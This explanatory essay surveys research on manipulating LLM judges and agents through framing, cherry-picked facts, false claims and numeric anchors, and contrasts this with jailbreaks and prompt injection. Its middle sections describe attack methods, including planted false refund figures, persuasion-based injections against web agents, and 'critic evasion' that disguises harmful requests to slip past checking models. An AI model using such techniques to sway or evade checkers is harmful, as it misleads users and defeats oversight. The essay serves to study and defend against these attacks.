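# Manipulating an AI's judgment without breaking any of its rules

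## What does it mean to manipulate a model's judgment, and how is that different from a jailbreak?

Organisations now ask large language models (LLMs), the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, to make judgments. A model may grade essays, rank products, sort security alerts, review changes to a program or weigh the two sides of a dispute. Researchers call a model in this role an LLM judge. Much of what it reads comes from people with a stake in its verdict. Judgment manipulation means changing a model's verdict, score or stated probability through context that gives no good reason for the change, while the model stays within permitted behaviour. A jailbreak, by contrast, is an input that gets a model to produce something its rules tell it to refuse.

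Suppose a company asks an AI purchasing assistant which of two pumps to buy. One pump's seal failed in six of its maker's ten endurance trials, but the maker's report describes only the four successful ones, with accurate pressures and running times. The assistant reads the report, concludes that the pump is durable and recommends it, so the company buys a pump that failed most of its trials. Every sentence in the report is true, none is an instruction to the assistant, and recommending a pump is the job the company gave the assistant, so it had nothing to refuse.

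Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured a milder influence of this kind on AI shopping assistants. They showed a model two products with the same price, rating and specifications, varied one sentence in the listings, and raised the price of the favoured product until the model chose it only half the time. The price premium at that point measures how much the sentence influenced the model's choice. In one version, both listings gave the same return statistic, one as the share of buyers who keep the product and the other as the share who return it. OpenAI's GPT-4o preferred the headphones described by the share who keep them until they cost about 22% more. Meta's Llama-3.3-70B showed no preference even at equal prices, and GPT-4o treated a percentage and the equivalent fraction alike. The test forced a choice between two product cards, covered six pairs of headphones,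 and used models from 2024, so the 22% describes GPT-4o on that task, not shopping assistants in general.

### The judge as a function

We can treat a judge as a function *J* that takes a case *x* and a context *c* and returns a verdict *J*(*x*, *c*). The case is the thing being judged, such as a pump, an essay or a change to a program. The context is everything else the model reads, including its instructions, any covering note, and the choice and wording of the facts. If *c*₀ is a neutral context, manipulation means choosing a *c* that makes *J*(*x*, *c*) differ from *J*(*x*, *c*₀) even though *c* gives no good reason for the difference.

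Experiments keep the material being judged the same and change the context around it. For instance, *Context Over Content* (2026) kept 1,520 responses from three benchmarks fixed and changed only one sentence in the judge's standing instructions, about the consequences of its verdict. Any shift in the verdicts must then come from that sentence. A common measure is the flip rate, the share of cases in which a change of context reverses the verdict.

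A flip alone does not prove manipulation, though. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) also counts flips after adding context that does not change the correct label, but that context is a short explanation of a regional or recent term the judge may not know. A judge that changes its verdict after learning what a word means may well be correcting a mistake. It can also be hard to decide what counts as neutral context. The plain record of all ten trials works for the pump, but neither wording of the return statistic is more neutral than the other. In that case, the most one can ask is that the judge reach the same verdict under both.

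### What counts as a reason to move

The definition leans on the phrase "no good reason", and probability theory gives it a fairly exact meaning. Bayes' rule describes how a piece of evidence should change a belief. In its odds form, the odds after seeing the evidence equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false:

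A prior probability of 50% is odds of 1 to 1. Multiplying those odds by the likelihood ratio of 4 gives posterior odds of 4 to 1, or a probability of 4/5 = 80%.

Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1 is equally probable whether a claim is true or false, so it should not change a judge's belief in the claim. For example, a judge that already knows what share of buyers return a product learns nothing more about its quality from being told what share keep it, so the restatement has a likelihood ratio of 1.

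The pump case is less simple. Say a durable pump passes 80% of its trials and a poor one passes 40%, and the assistant starts at even odds. Each pass then doubles the odds that the pump is durable, and each failure divides them by three. The full record of four passes and six failures gives odds of 16 to 729, or a probability of about 2%. If the assistant sees only the four passes and treats them as the full record, the odds are 16 to 1, or a probability of about 94%.

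But the assistant should not take them at face value, because it has learned only that a seller found four passes to show. Suppose it knows that the maker ran ten trials and would report four passes whenever it had them. A durable pump yields at least four passes in ten almost every time, and a poor one does so about 62% of the time, so the likelihood ratio is about 1.6. From the report alone, the assistant should put the chance that the pump is durable at about 62% and ask about the other six trials. Answering 94% instead of 62% is a failure of judgment, but the gap between 62% and 2% comes from facts that the assistant never saw and could not have worked out from the report.

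An evaluator can also check an assistant's stated probabilities for calibration, meaning whether they match how often the statements turn out true. An assistant may be well calibrated on honest reports but poorly calibrated on selected ones.

### Three grades of manipulation

Manipulations differ in what a judge would need in order to undo them.

Framing, the mildest grade of manipulation, presents the same facts with different wording or emphasis, so the model already has all the information it needs. *JANUS* (2026), a benchmark for slanted but factually grounded writing, scores framing by comparing each sentence with a neutral statement of the same fact. A sentence scores 1 if its wording favours the goal of the institution behind it, 0 if it is neutral, and −1 if it works against that goal. Softening a bad fact and amplifying a good one both count as favourable. Anchors (earlier numbers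 or verdicts that pull a later estimate towards themselves) and padding with neutral material are similar to framing, because they remove nothing from the record and add nothing that bears on the case.

The pump maker's report belongs to the second grade, in which the facts are true but chosen to leave out others that would have changed the conclusion. The judge's best response is to notice the gap and say so. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) gives a fact-checking model a way to do that. The model can answer that the evidence supports a claim, refutes it, is insufficient, or conflicts. Under its instructions, the last answer also covers claims that are literally true but leave out important context.

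The third grade consists of false claims that are hard to check, which the judge can counter only with help from outside the text. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) tested these claims in a simulated market where AI agents bought from restaurants and building contractors on behalf of customers. Some businesses added invented awards, certifications or customer numbers to their descriptions. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted, with the manipulating business typically receiving less than one payment out of a possible three. But false credentials and false popularity raised payments from GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B-2507. All of these models are at least a year old, so the result is better evidence of differences between models than of how current ones behave.

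The definition of manipulation only loosely fits this last grade, because a judge that accepts a well-made forgery may have made no error in reasoning. In that case, the error was made by whoever let a claim from someone with a stake in the outcome reach the judge unchecked.

### Where persuasion ends

A model whose judgment nothing could influence would be safe from manipulation, but it would also be useless. *Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026) measured both how much models benefit from good advice and how easily bad advice misleads them. The study gave six recent models (Grok 4.5, GPT-5.6 Terra, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash, Qwen3.8-27B and Claude Opus 4.8) tasks with one best answer and at least one harmful one: finding a safe download among infected websites, choosing the best of several second-hand listings when one was a scam, and picking the code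 change that actually fixed a security hole. Another model, GPT-5, had the right answer and sent suggestions. The researchers sometimes told it to help and sometimes to mislead, but in either case the model doing the task saw only "a suggestion from an external advisor".

Without advice, the models solved between 67% and 74% of the tasks on average. Misleading advice cut that by about 41 percentage points, and by 46 points in the shopping task. Helpful advice given through the same channel raised it by about 20 points, to 91%. The set had only 24 tasks, but the effects were large. When asked to rate the suggested step before acting on it, the models rated helpful steps above zero and harmful ones below zero on average. So they could partly tell good advice from bad, but often followed the bad advice anyway.

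Philosophers and psychologists have mostly studied people when asking how the persuasion a judge should respond to differs from the manipulation it should resist. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) is a Google DeepMind study of AI systems that try to influence humans. It describes rational persuasion as offering relevant facts and sound reasons, and succeeding only if they survive the target's scrutiny. It describes manipulation as deliberately bypassing or weakening the target's capacity to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting information. The study treats deception as a kind of manipulation that deliberately causes false beliefs, and it distinguishes manipulation from coercion, which forcibly restricts a person's choices, and nudging, which rearranges how the choices appear.

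Two parts of that account, intent and bypassing reason, apply poorly to a model. An honest supplier who happens to write cheerfully shifts the verdict as much as a calculating one, and an experiment can measure the shift without knowing anybody's motives. The idea of bypassing reason is unclear even for humans. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) argues that this test counts too much as manipulation, since people accept much testimony without conscious reasoning and believing what someone tells you is hardly being manipulated, and that it also misses some real manipulation.

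A more practical way to distinguish persuasion from manipulation of an AI judge is to compare the verdict with the evidence. Persuasion moves the verdict about as far as the likelihood ratio warrants, while manipulation moves it further or in the wrong direction. A rough check is to ask whether the verdict would change if the judge learned how the context was produced. A manipulated verdict should change once the judge sees the six missing trials, the alternative wording or the proof that an award never existed. Such disclosure doesn't weaken a sound argument, even when the person making it has money at stake.

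Many real cases mix information with persuasive wording. When Buecheler and colleagues added a sentence saying that audio experts recommend a pair of headphones, GPT-4o kept choosing that pair up to a premium of about 20%. With the same sentence on a coffee machine, it accepted a premium of only about 2%, but with an endorsement suited to coffee machines, it accepted about 22%. GPT-4o was therefore responding to relevance, as a sensible buyer would. The experiment can't show whether an anonymous endorsement justifies a 20% premium, because it doesn't separate the effect of the information from the effect of the wording. The return statistic is a cleaner test because the information there is identical.

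### Jailbreaks, prompt injection and judgment manipulation

People often confuse jailbreaks with prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in material a model reads and the model follows them as if they came from its user. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) separates the two by the attacker's aim. A jailbreaker is usually the user, who types directly to the model and wants prohibited content. An attacker who uses indirect prompt injection hides a command in a web page, email or document and waits for the model to fetch it. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* likewise describes a third party who slips malicious instructions into the conversation between the user and the AI.

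| | Jailbreak | Prompt injection | Judgment manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker wants | Content or actions that the model's rules forbid | Obedience to the attacker's instruction in place of the user's | A favourable verdict on a task the user really set |
| What the model does wrong | Complies when it should refuse | Obeys text that it should only have read | Gives context more weight than it deserves |
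| Does the model break a rule? | Yes, about what it may produce | Yes, about whose instructions count | No |
| What a filter could detect | A harmful request or a harmful answer | A command where only information belongs | Often nothing in the text itself; gaps and falsehoods show only against an outside record |

Refusal training, the safety training that teaches a model to decline requests classed as harmful, addresses the first column, but the third contains little for it to refuse. Filters struggle with cases on the border between the second and third. According to OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection*, fully developed attacks usually get past a system that sorts incoming text into malicious and ordinary, because detecting them becomes as hard as detecting a lie, and the filter often lacks the necessary context.

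That border is in dispute. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) takes the narrow view that a prompt injection must contain an instruction written by the attacker. In *Beyond Instruction Override*, a benchmark from Amazon, Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026) count planted content as an injection, whatever its wording, if it tries to influence a decision that its source has no authority to determine. In their main example, a user asks an AI agent to settle a dispute over a damaged item and to take the refund amount from the platform's order record, which lists $899.99. The buyer's evidence claims the right figure is $1,074.99. The agent stays on task but pays too much. If the user had asked only for the buyer's stated reason for wanting a refund, a lie in that answer would count as misinformation rather than an injection, because the buyer is the proper source for it.

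For each of 90 cases, they wrote up to six kinds of attack with the same harmful outcome. One kind targets the agent's goal, usually by demanding the outcome outright. The others misstate the rule that applies, the options available, the consequences of acting, the meaning of a figure or the current state of affairs. With no defence in place, falsehoods about rules, options and the state of affairs succeeded more often than attacks on the goal, on average across five models (Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, GLM-5, Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V3.1). A defence that detects and removes suspected injections cut the success rate of attacks on the goal to 2.4%, but false readings of a figure still worked 9.5% of the time and false statements about the state of affairs 12.1%. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) found a similar pattern in an AI judge that inspects the record of another agent's work. Telling the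 judge that a certain category was present moved its verdict far more than asking it to check for that category.

Under the authority test, then, much third-grade manipulation is also prompt injection. The table uses the narrow sense, which has the advantage of keeping a separate name for influence that works without a command. Prompt injection and judgment manipulation can still share a goal. OpenAI's *Prompt injections* gives the example of an assistant that recommends a worse apartment than its user's preferences call for. Under the narrow sense, this is injection if an order in the listing caused the recommendation, and judgment manipulation if flattering description alone did.

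Which of the three is going on depends on the target, not the technique. The target may be a rule about what the model may do, its sense of whose orders to follow, or its estimate of the case in front of it. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) puts a procurement bot under a rule requiring certified vendors and has an employee mention a tight budget, an urgent deadline or a manager's spoken approval. A bot that then picks an uncertified vendor has broken its rule. If both vendors are certified, the same remark about the budget can affect only a judgment that the bot is free to make, and may even be useful information. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* uses classic principles of persuasion, such as authority and scarcity, in planted instructions that pull web agents away from their tasks. In *Exploiting Synergistic Cognitive Biases to Bypass Safety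 in LLMs*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used familiar cognitive biases to get a wide range of models past their refusals.

### "Semantic manipulation" in *AI Agent Traps*

Security researchers have begun to include influence without commands in their classifications of attacks. *AI Agent Traps* (Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, surveys how web pages and other digital material can misdirect an AI agent that reads them. It sorts these traps into six classes by what each one attacks: the agent's perception, its reasoning, its memory and learning, its actions, the joint behaviour of many agents, or the human overseer. The class aimed at reasoning, "semantic manipulation", shapes the information an agent draws on without using overt commands, so it can get past filters that look for them.

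The class has three members. The first, biased phrasing and framing, fills a source with emotional or authoritative language. For example, a vendor might call its product "the industry-standard solution" throughout a page that an agent will summarise. Franklin and colleagues say such phrases skew the statistical make-up of the text the model reads, which makes its summary more likely to reflect the skew. The second, which they call oversight and critic evasion, tries to get a harmful request past a checking model by disguising it as a security exercise or teaching material. In the third, "persona hyperstition", descriptions of a model's personality spread online, return to the model through search or retraining, and lead it to behave as described.

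Only the first of these is judgment manipulation in the strict sense. Critic evasion targets the checker's verdict, but usually to get a forbidden request through, and much of the evidence Franklin and colleagues cite for it comes from jailbreaks. Persona hyperstition changes a model's general behaviour and need not affect its verdict on any particular case. False statements planted in a document store that an agent searches would count as third-grade manipulation, but the paper classifies them under memory. This mismatch arises because the paper sorts attacks by the component they target. That helps an engineer decide where to put a defence, but it does not show whether the agent had a good reason to change its mind.

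The paper reviews other people's experiments and reports none of its own. In a post on X quoted in The Decoder's *Google Deepmind study exposes six "traps"*, Franklin wrote that every type of trap has documented proof-of-concept attacks. The paper, however, describes the traps for groups of agents and for human overseers as more theoretical, and notes that many of its categories still have no standard benchmark. It also states that traps are often "indistinguishable from benign persuasive language", which makes them hard to detect at the scale of the web.

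## Does describing the same facts differently change the verdict?

Biased phrasing, the first trap in that class, has long been studied in people. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked volunteers to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One group of 152 read that the first programme would save 200 people, and that the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the first programme. A second group of 155 read that 400 people would die under the first programme, and that the second had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the first programme, although saving 200 of the 600 people means that the other 400 die.

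Tversky and Kahneman's explanation was that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and tend to avoid risk when they stand to gain and accept it when they stand to lose. The word "saved" sets the reference point at 600 deaths, and "die" sets it at zero.

Each volunteer saw only one version, so the experiment compares groups and can't show any one person changing their mind. A researcher can give both versions to the same model and measure how often its verdict changes.

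Some researchers who test models use "framing" only for logically equivalent wordings, as Tversky and Kahneman did. Others also use it for building an assumption into the question, or for retelling the whole case so that one value stands out. It matters whether the question or the description of the case changes, because the organisation that runs an AI judge usually writes the question, while an interested party often writes the description.

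### Logically equivalent wording

A judge that answers yes to "Is this comment toxic?" should answer no to "Is this comment non-toxic?" In *When Wording Steers the Evaluation*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) put pairs of questions like this to 14 LLM judges. Reasoning step by step before each answer, the judges assessed 1,000 answers for truth, 1,000 comments for toxicity, 1,000 sentences for grammaticality, and 300 responses to jailbreak attempts for whether they gave usable help towards a prohibited goal. A pair counted as inconsistent if the judge gave the same answer to both questions.

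All 14 judges contradicted themselves on some pairs. The table gives the percentage of inconsistent pairs for eight of them, along with each judge's lean towards yes (positive) or no (negative) in percentage points.

| Judge | Truth | Jailbreak | Toxicity | Grammar | Average | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 5.6 | 10.7 | 2.1 | 4.7 | 5.8 | −1.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 6.1 | 6.7 | 3.2 | 6.8 | 5.7 | −0.8 |
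| GPT-4o | 8.5 | 10.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 | 7.6 | −0.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 15.5 | 5.5 | 3.2 | 7.4 | 7.9 | +2.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 9.3 | 11.0 | 4.8 | 2.9 | 7.0 | +2.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 17.8 | 12.7 | 70.9 | 4.3 | 26.4 | −3.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 84.7 | 63.0 | 44.9 | 45.4 | 59.5 | −18.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 59.4 | 80.1 | 34.2 | 91.6 | 66.3 | +0.2 |

Larger models did much better, but they could still do poorly on a particular task. Qwen 2.5 14B contradicted itself on 4% of the grammar pairs but 71% of the toxicity pairs. GPT-5's worst result was on a safety task, checking for successful jailbreaks.

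The lean partly explains these contradictions. A consistent judge answers yes to exactly one question in each pair, so half of its answers are yes. If a judge answers yes to both questions in a share *a* of the pairs and no to both in a share *b*, its inconsistency is *a* + *b* and its share of yes answers is 50% + (*a* − *b*)/2. The direction of the lean therefore shows which kind of contradiction is more common. Meta's Llama models leaned towards yes and OpenAI's towards no, with Qwen models on both sides. A judge that leans towards no will let borderline comments through when asked whether they are toxic, and flag the same comments when asked whether they are non-toxic.

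The lean is a poor guide to how often a judge contradicts itself, though. Llama 3.2 1B was inconsistent on two-thirds of the pairs but had almost no lean, because across the four tasks it answered yes to both versions about as often as it answered no to both. A model that small may handle negation badly. Hwang, Lee and colleagues note that they tested negated rewording, not the gains and losses of the classic experiments. They also read the judges' written reasoning and found that models often used flawed arguments to defend both of two contradictory verdicts, so a plausible explanation is weak evidence that the wording had no effect.

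The CFA Institute, a professional body for investment analysts, used a design closer to Tversky and Kahneman's in *Managing LLM Bias in Investing* (2026). It sent 900 prompts covering ten hypothetical investment scenarios to each of nine OpenAI models, changing only whether the wording was positive or negative. One scenario described the same annual client figures as either 77% retention or 23% churn (the share of clients who left), according to EconoTimes' *CFA Study Finds Prompt Framing Alters Some AI Investment Scores* (2026).

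Framing most strongly and consistently affected assessments of client retention and drawdown (how far an investment falls from its peak). The effect was weaker or less consistent in the other eight scenarios, which included credit defaults, concentration risk, stress tests and portfolio performance. A firm therefore can't apply one estimate of the framing effect to everything a model assesses.

Adding a definition of framing bias to the prompt did not significantly reduce the effect, perhaps because a definition doesn't show which way the current wording is pushing the model. Rewriting the prompt by hand to give both the positive and the negative reading reduced the effect most. The results come from one company's models and invented scenarios, so they may not hold for other models or in live investment work.

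A common explanation for these effects is that models learn from human writing. In Auburn University's *Testing how AI makes investment related decisions* (2026), Stace Sirmans lists framing among several investor-like distortions in LLMs and calls this unsurprising given their training data. That explanation fits the CFA Institute's results better than the toxicity questions, where Llama and GPT models lean in opposite directions even though both learned from human text. Hwang, Lee and colleagues suggest that the later stages of training, or the way a model generates its answers, may be responsible.

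More recent models show a related inconsistency when the description stays the same and only the task changes. *LLMs choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes 25,920 calls to Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. In its example, a business has two sales leads, one with an 80% chance of a $300 job and the other with a 20% chance of a $1,400 job. When asked which lead to call first, a model picks the safer one. When asked in a separate session what each lead is worth, it puts a higher price on the riskier one. Only the pricing matches the expected values, which are $240 for the safer lead and $280 for the riskier one. Choosing and pricing are different tasks, so this is related to framing but not the same effect. Still, a business that acted on both answers would rank its leads in opposite orders.

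### Assumptions built into the question

People often include a guess in their questions. Someone who wants to sue a national chain whose local branch has closed may ask a model whether this is a consumer-law question, when the real difficulty is the procedural question of whom to name in the claim. In *Framing QA*, Kim, Bean and colleagues (2026) tested whether such guesses bias a model's answers towards them. They collected 756 cases from law, medicine, finance and household robotics. Domain experts determined the right answer to each case, a language model drafted many ways of asking about it, and the experts accepted or rejected the drafts.

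Some questions introduced the assumption by naming a possible answer. Others were neutral but came with a premise that favoured one answer, and a third set included both a named answer and a premise. Nine open models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Phi families, with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters, answered the legal, medical and financial questions in a few words, without reasoning first.

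On neutral multiple-choice questions, the models were right 55–62% of the time. Averaged over its different placements, framing that favoured the right answer gave 70–90% accuracy, and framing that favoured a wrong one gave 48–62%. The second range hides much larger drops in some cases. When the question itself named a wrong answer, accuracy was 27.5% for Mistral 7B and 29.3% for Gemma 3 4B, but 61.0% for Llama 3.1 70B.

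A premise that favoured a wrong answer did not lower accuracy when the question was neutral. Accuracy was between 67% and 85%, higher than with no premise, possibly because the premise drew attention to a real detail of the case. When both the premise and the question were biased, the results were similar to those for the biased question alone. So the answer suggested by the question lowered these models' accuracy, and the biased premise added little to that effect.

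Kim and colleagues also report a stricter score, which credits a model with a case only if it answers every version correctly. All nine models scored 0.0% on yes-or-no questions. Each case has about 63 such questions on average, so even a model that was right 99% of the time, with independent errors, would answer them all correctly in only about 53% of cases. The models' average accuracy on these questions was also just 52–61%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The multiple-choice results are better evidence of framing effects because they include a neutral question for comparison.

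In the robotics test, GPT-4.1 mini directed a simulated household robot. It completed an average of 56% of the task under neutral instructions, 55% when the instructions were biased in the right direction and 52% when they were biased in the wrong direction. The gap reached six points when both the premise and the instruction were biased. Instructions biased in the wrong direction also led the system to revise its plan more often, about 10 times per episode compared with 8.9 under neutral ones. These differences are small for 162 episodes. Kim and colleagues leave two groups to future work: models that reason before answering, and closed models on the text questions. Many organisations now use these models as judges.

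### Retelling the case

A party to a dispute can choose how to describe the facts, even though it seldom writes the question the judge must answer. In *Framing Matters*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) built the FRAGILE benchmark to measure how such descriptions affect verdicts. It contains 24,070 choices between two options, drawn from moral dilemmas, medical triage, US Supreme Court cases and conflicts between social roles, such as a person's duties to an employer and to family.

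FRAGILE uses three kinds of reframing. Value-tinted narration uses a particular value, such as security or independence, to guide the reader's attention without naming it. Temporal framing describes one option's consequences as immediate and the other's as distant. Narrative vividness turns a plain option into a short action scene. The researchers first recorded which option a model preferred, then used the framing to favor the other one. The flip rate therefore measures how often deliberate reframing changes a decision, which is what someone with a stake in the outcome would want to know.

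A flip rate of 40% means little without a baseline. Models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. If a judge favours the petitioner in a close case 60% of the time, two runs on identical text will disagree 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48% of the time. Hwang, Kim and colleagues took the majority of ten answers, which reduces this noise but doesn't remove it. Harmless rewording can also change a close decision. The researchers therefore counted flips in a paraphrase baseline as well, where the words change but the emphasis stays the same.

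The table shows the percentage of decisions that flipped under each kind of framing, with the matching paraphrase figure after the slash.

| Framing | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value-tinted narration | 39.9 / 18.0 | 36.3 / 21.4 | 47.2 / 21.5 |
| Temporal framing | 30.2 / 23.3 | 23.0 / 15.9 | 37.9 / 19.8 |
| Narrative vividness | 17.4 / 18.5 | 8.6 / 11.3 | 14.0 / 14.0 |

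Vividness seems to change up to 17% of decisions, but the effect disappears against the baseline. Value-tinted narration flipped 15 to 26 percentage points more decisions than paraphrasing did. In the Supreme Court cases, it reversed 40–49% of the models' rulings, compared with 19–25% for paraphrases. It also changed decisions that were not close calls. Counting only flips that came with a large shift in the spread of a model's answers, it still changed 35% of Mistral's decisions and 36% of Qwen's, about twice the paraphrase figures.

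The three models in the table are small and old. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite showed the same order of effects, with value-tinted narration flipping 30.5% and 40.6% of their decisions. A further run on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model gave a flip rate of 86%, with an equally high rate for vividness, which barely affected the other models. The paper doesn't explain this outlier, so the result is poor evidence that larger models are more easily swayed.

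These results depend on the rewritten texts keeping the facts the same. GPT-4.1-mini scored each text from 1 to 5 on how well it preserved them, and the researchers discarded texts that scored below 3. Three graduate-level researchers also rated a sample, and their average score was at least 4.5 for every kind of framing. Their ratings agreed moderately with the model's (a rank correlation of 0.62). But both the model and the human raters gave their lowest scores to value-tinted narration, the framing with the largest effect.

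In one of the paper's own examples, sacrificing a child in the original dilemma would certainly avert a disaster that might end civilisation. The retelling describes the sacrifice as "the one action that will prevent it", which rules out alternatives that the original left open, and omits the effect on the child's family. It still received full marks for preserving the facts. Some of the changed verdicts may therefore be reasonable responses to changed facts, so the figures for value-tinted retellings are better read as an upper estimate of the effect of wording alone.

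### When the choice of words is evidence

Even a rewording that keeps the facts the same can carry information, because speakers choose their words for reasons. Suppose firms with healthy client figures write "retention" 80% of the time, and firms with poor figures do so 40% of the time. The word then has a likelihood ratio of 2, and a judge that started at even odds should now put the probability of healthy figures at about 67%. The same goes for a seller's product description or a programmer's note on a code change. Tversky and Kahneman's volunteers may have made a similar inference, since they could have read "200 people will be saved" as meaning at least 200.

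This objection still applies when the experimenter assigns the wording. The assigned wording carries no information, but the model isn't told that, and it may be applying a rule that works well on ordinary text. To show an error of judgment, an experiment has to remove the information that wording normally carries or measure it separately.

The toxicity questions remove nearly all the information that framing could carry. The judge is given the whole comment, and a moderation system uses the same question for every comment, so the question's wording can't reveal anything about a particular one. If two verdicts on the same comment contradict each other, one must be wrong. FramingQA removes only part of the information. It holds the case fixed and has expert answers to check against, but a user's guess is often informed, so some deference to it would be sensible. Deferring so much that a small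 model's accuracy falls from above 50% to 28% is much harder to defend.

FRAGILE's temporal framing is the weakest evidence on this point. It had its largest effect in medical triage, where it flipped 55% to 79% of decisions in the three small models. The framing described the option the model had passed over in terms of "right now" and the one it had preferred in terms of the months ahead. Triage is supposed to respond to urgency, so a model that changed its choice may have been right to do so.

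Another approach is to ask models for a belief and a decision separately. In *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong*, Zheng (2026) had models choose between a safe and a risky asset after viewing images unrelated to the payoffs. Positive images raised the share of risky choices by 16.8 percentage points. The models' stated probabilities that the risky asset was good hardly changed and stayed close to what Bayes' rule prescribes. If the models had treated the images as evidence, those probabilities should have risen too. The study used images, but the same two questions would work for wording.

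A researcher could also tell the judge that a coin toss picked the wording, or show it both versions together, so that the wording no longer reveals anything about the speaker. The CFA Institute's balanced prompts showed both versions, and they reduced the framing effect more than any other method it tried. But that result doesn't show whether the judge was swayed by the slant itself or by what the wording hinted about the speaker, because a balanced prompt removes both. The coin toss would separate the two explanations because it removes only the hint.

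## How do earlier numbers, earlier verdicts and source labels pull an assessment?

Psychologists have long used devices like that coin toss. In 1974 Tversky and Kahneman described an experiment in which volunteers saw a wheel of fortune stop at either 10 or 65. They said whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than that number, then estimated the percentage. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the estimate was 25% after a 10 and 45% after a 65.

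The wheel's number carries no information about the United Nations, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and it should not have changed anyone's estimate. Tversky and Kahneman called its effect anchoring and proposed that people start from the number they have just seen and adjust too little.

The anchoring index measures the size of the pull as the gap between the two groups' estimates divided by the gap between the two anchors. Here it is (45 − 25)/(65 − 10) = 20/55, or about 0.36. An index of 0 means people ignored the anchor, and an index of 1 means their estimates moved as far as the anchor did.

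The index can also be read as a weight. Suppose someone's final estimate is *w* × anchor + (1 − *w*) × their own prior estimate. Raising the anchor by 55 points then raises the estimate by 55*w* points, so the index equals *w*. On average, the volunteers answered as if they gave the wheel's number 36% of the weight.

### Irrelevant numbers

In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026), Jhang ran a similar test on recent models with 50 factual questions. The high anchor was 1.5 times the true answer, and the low anchor was the true answer divided by 1.5. The prompt presented the anchor either as the output of an unrelated random-number generator or as a figure from a reliable reference source. Jhang calculated the index using logarithms, which suit quantities of very different sizes.

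When the number came from the random generator, Qwen3-8B had an index of 0.95. The high number was 2.25 times the low one, and the model's estimates after the high number were typically about 2.15 times those after the low one. gpt-oss-120b had an index of 0.04, which corresponds to a difference of about 3% between its estimates. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 also had small indices. Asking for five weighted estimates instead of one lowered Qwen3-8B's index to 0.34 but raised gpt-oss-120b's to 0.20.

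A model may have a small index because it resists anchors, or because it knows the answer and doesn't need the anchor. Jhang's screening showed that GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash already knew many of the answers. A judge scoring an essay or a disputed claim has no memorised answer to use. Borjigin and colleagues presented a related benchmark, AnchorBench, at the 2026 Conference on Language Modeling. According to Jhang, it separates plausible anchors from irrelevant ones across the different ways they enter a prompt.

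Older studies disagree about whether stronger models resist anchoring better. *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models* (Lou and Sun, 2024) found that anchoring persisted in the stronger GPT models of the time, even when the prompt told them to ignore the number. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (Huang, Bie and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 models, from Qwen2.5-0.5B to GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. Larger models anchored less than small ones, and reasoning models anchored least, though the effect was not negligible. In a pricing task, *Anchoring Bias in Generative AI* measured an anchoring index of 0.13 for GPT-4o and 0.06 for GPT-4.5, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 3 Beta and Sonar gave the same answer whichever anchor they saw. The test used one scenario with 20 runs per anchor, so it is weak evidence about other tasks.

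These studies all looked at the answers that models gave. *Anchors in the Machine* (Valencia-Clavijo, 2025) instead looked at the probability that six small models (Llama-2-7B, Phi-2, Gemma-2B, Falcon-RW-1B, GPT-Neo-125M and GPT-2) assigned to every whole percentage from 0 to 100. Weighting each percentage by its probability gives an expected answer, and comparing expected answers under the two anchors can reveal a pull too weak to change the model's top answer. The study repeated the United Nations question with anchors of 10 and 65, but left it out of the rankings because the models might have read about the original experiment. On new questions and pairs of numbers, the high anchor mostly raised the expected answer, by amounts that varied widely between models.

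Valencia-Clavijo also removed parts of the prompt in all 16 possible combinations to measure how much the anchor contributed to each answer's probability. The anchor's contribution did not always rise and fall with the shift in the answers, so we can't tell from a change in output alone which part of the prompt caused it.

### Where the pull travels inside a model

In *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026) traced the effect through the internal parts of four models, the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They turned 100 estimation questions into multiple choice, with nine options that included the true answer and both anchors. Each prompt began with a sentence about a slot machine showing a number or, in the control prompt, a meaningless string of the same length.

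In the tuned Qwen model, the low anchor lowered the expected answer by 14% of the range of options and the high anchor raised it by 20%. Since the options run roughly from one anchor to the other, adding the two shifts gives an index of about 0.34, close to the index for the volunteers in 1974. For the tuned Llama model, the index is about 0.09.

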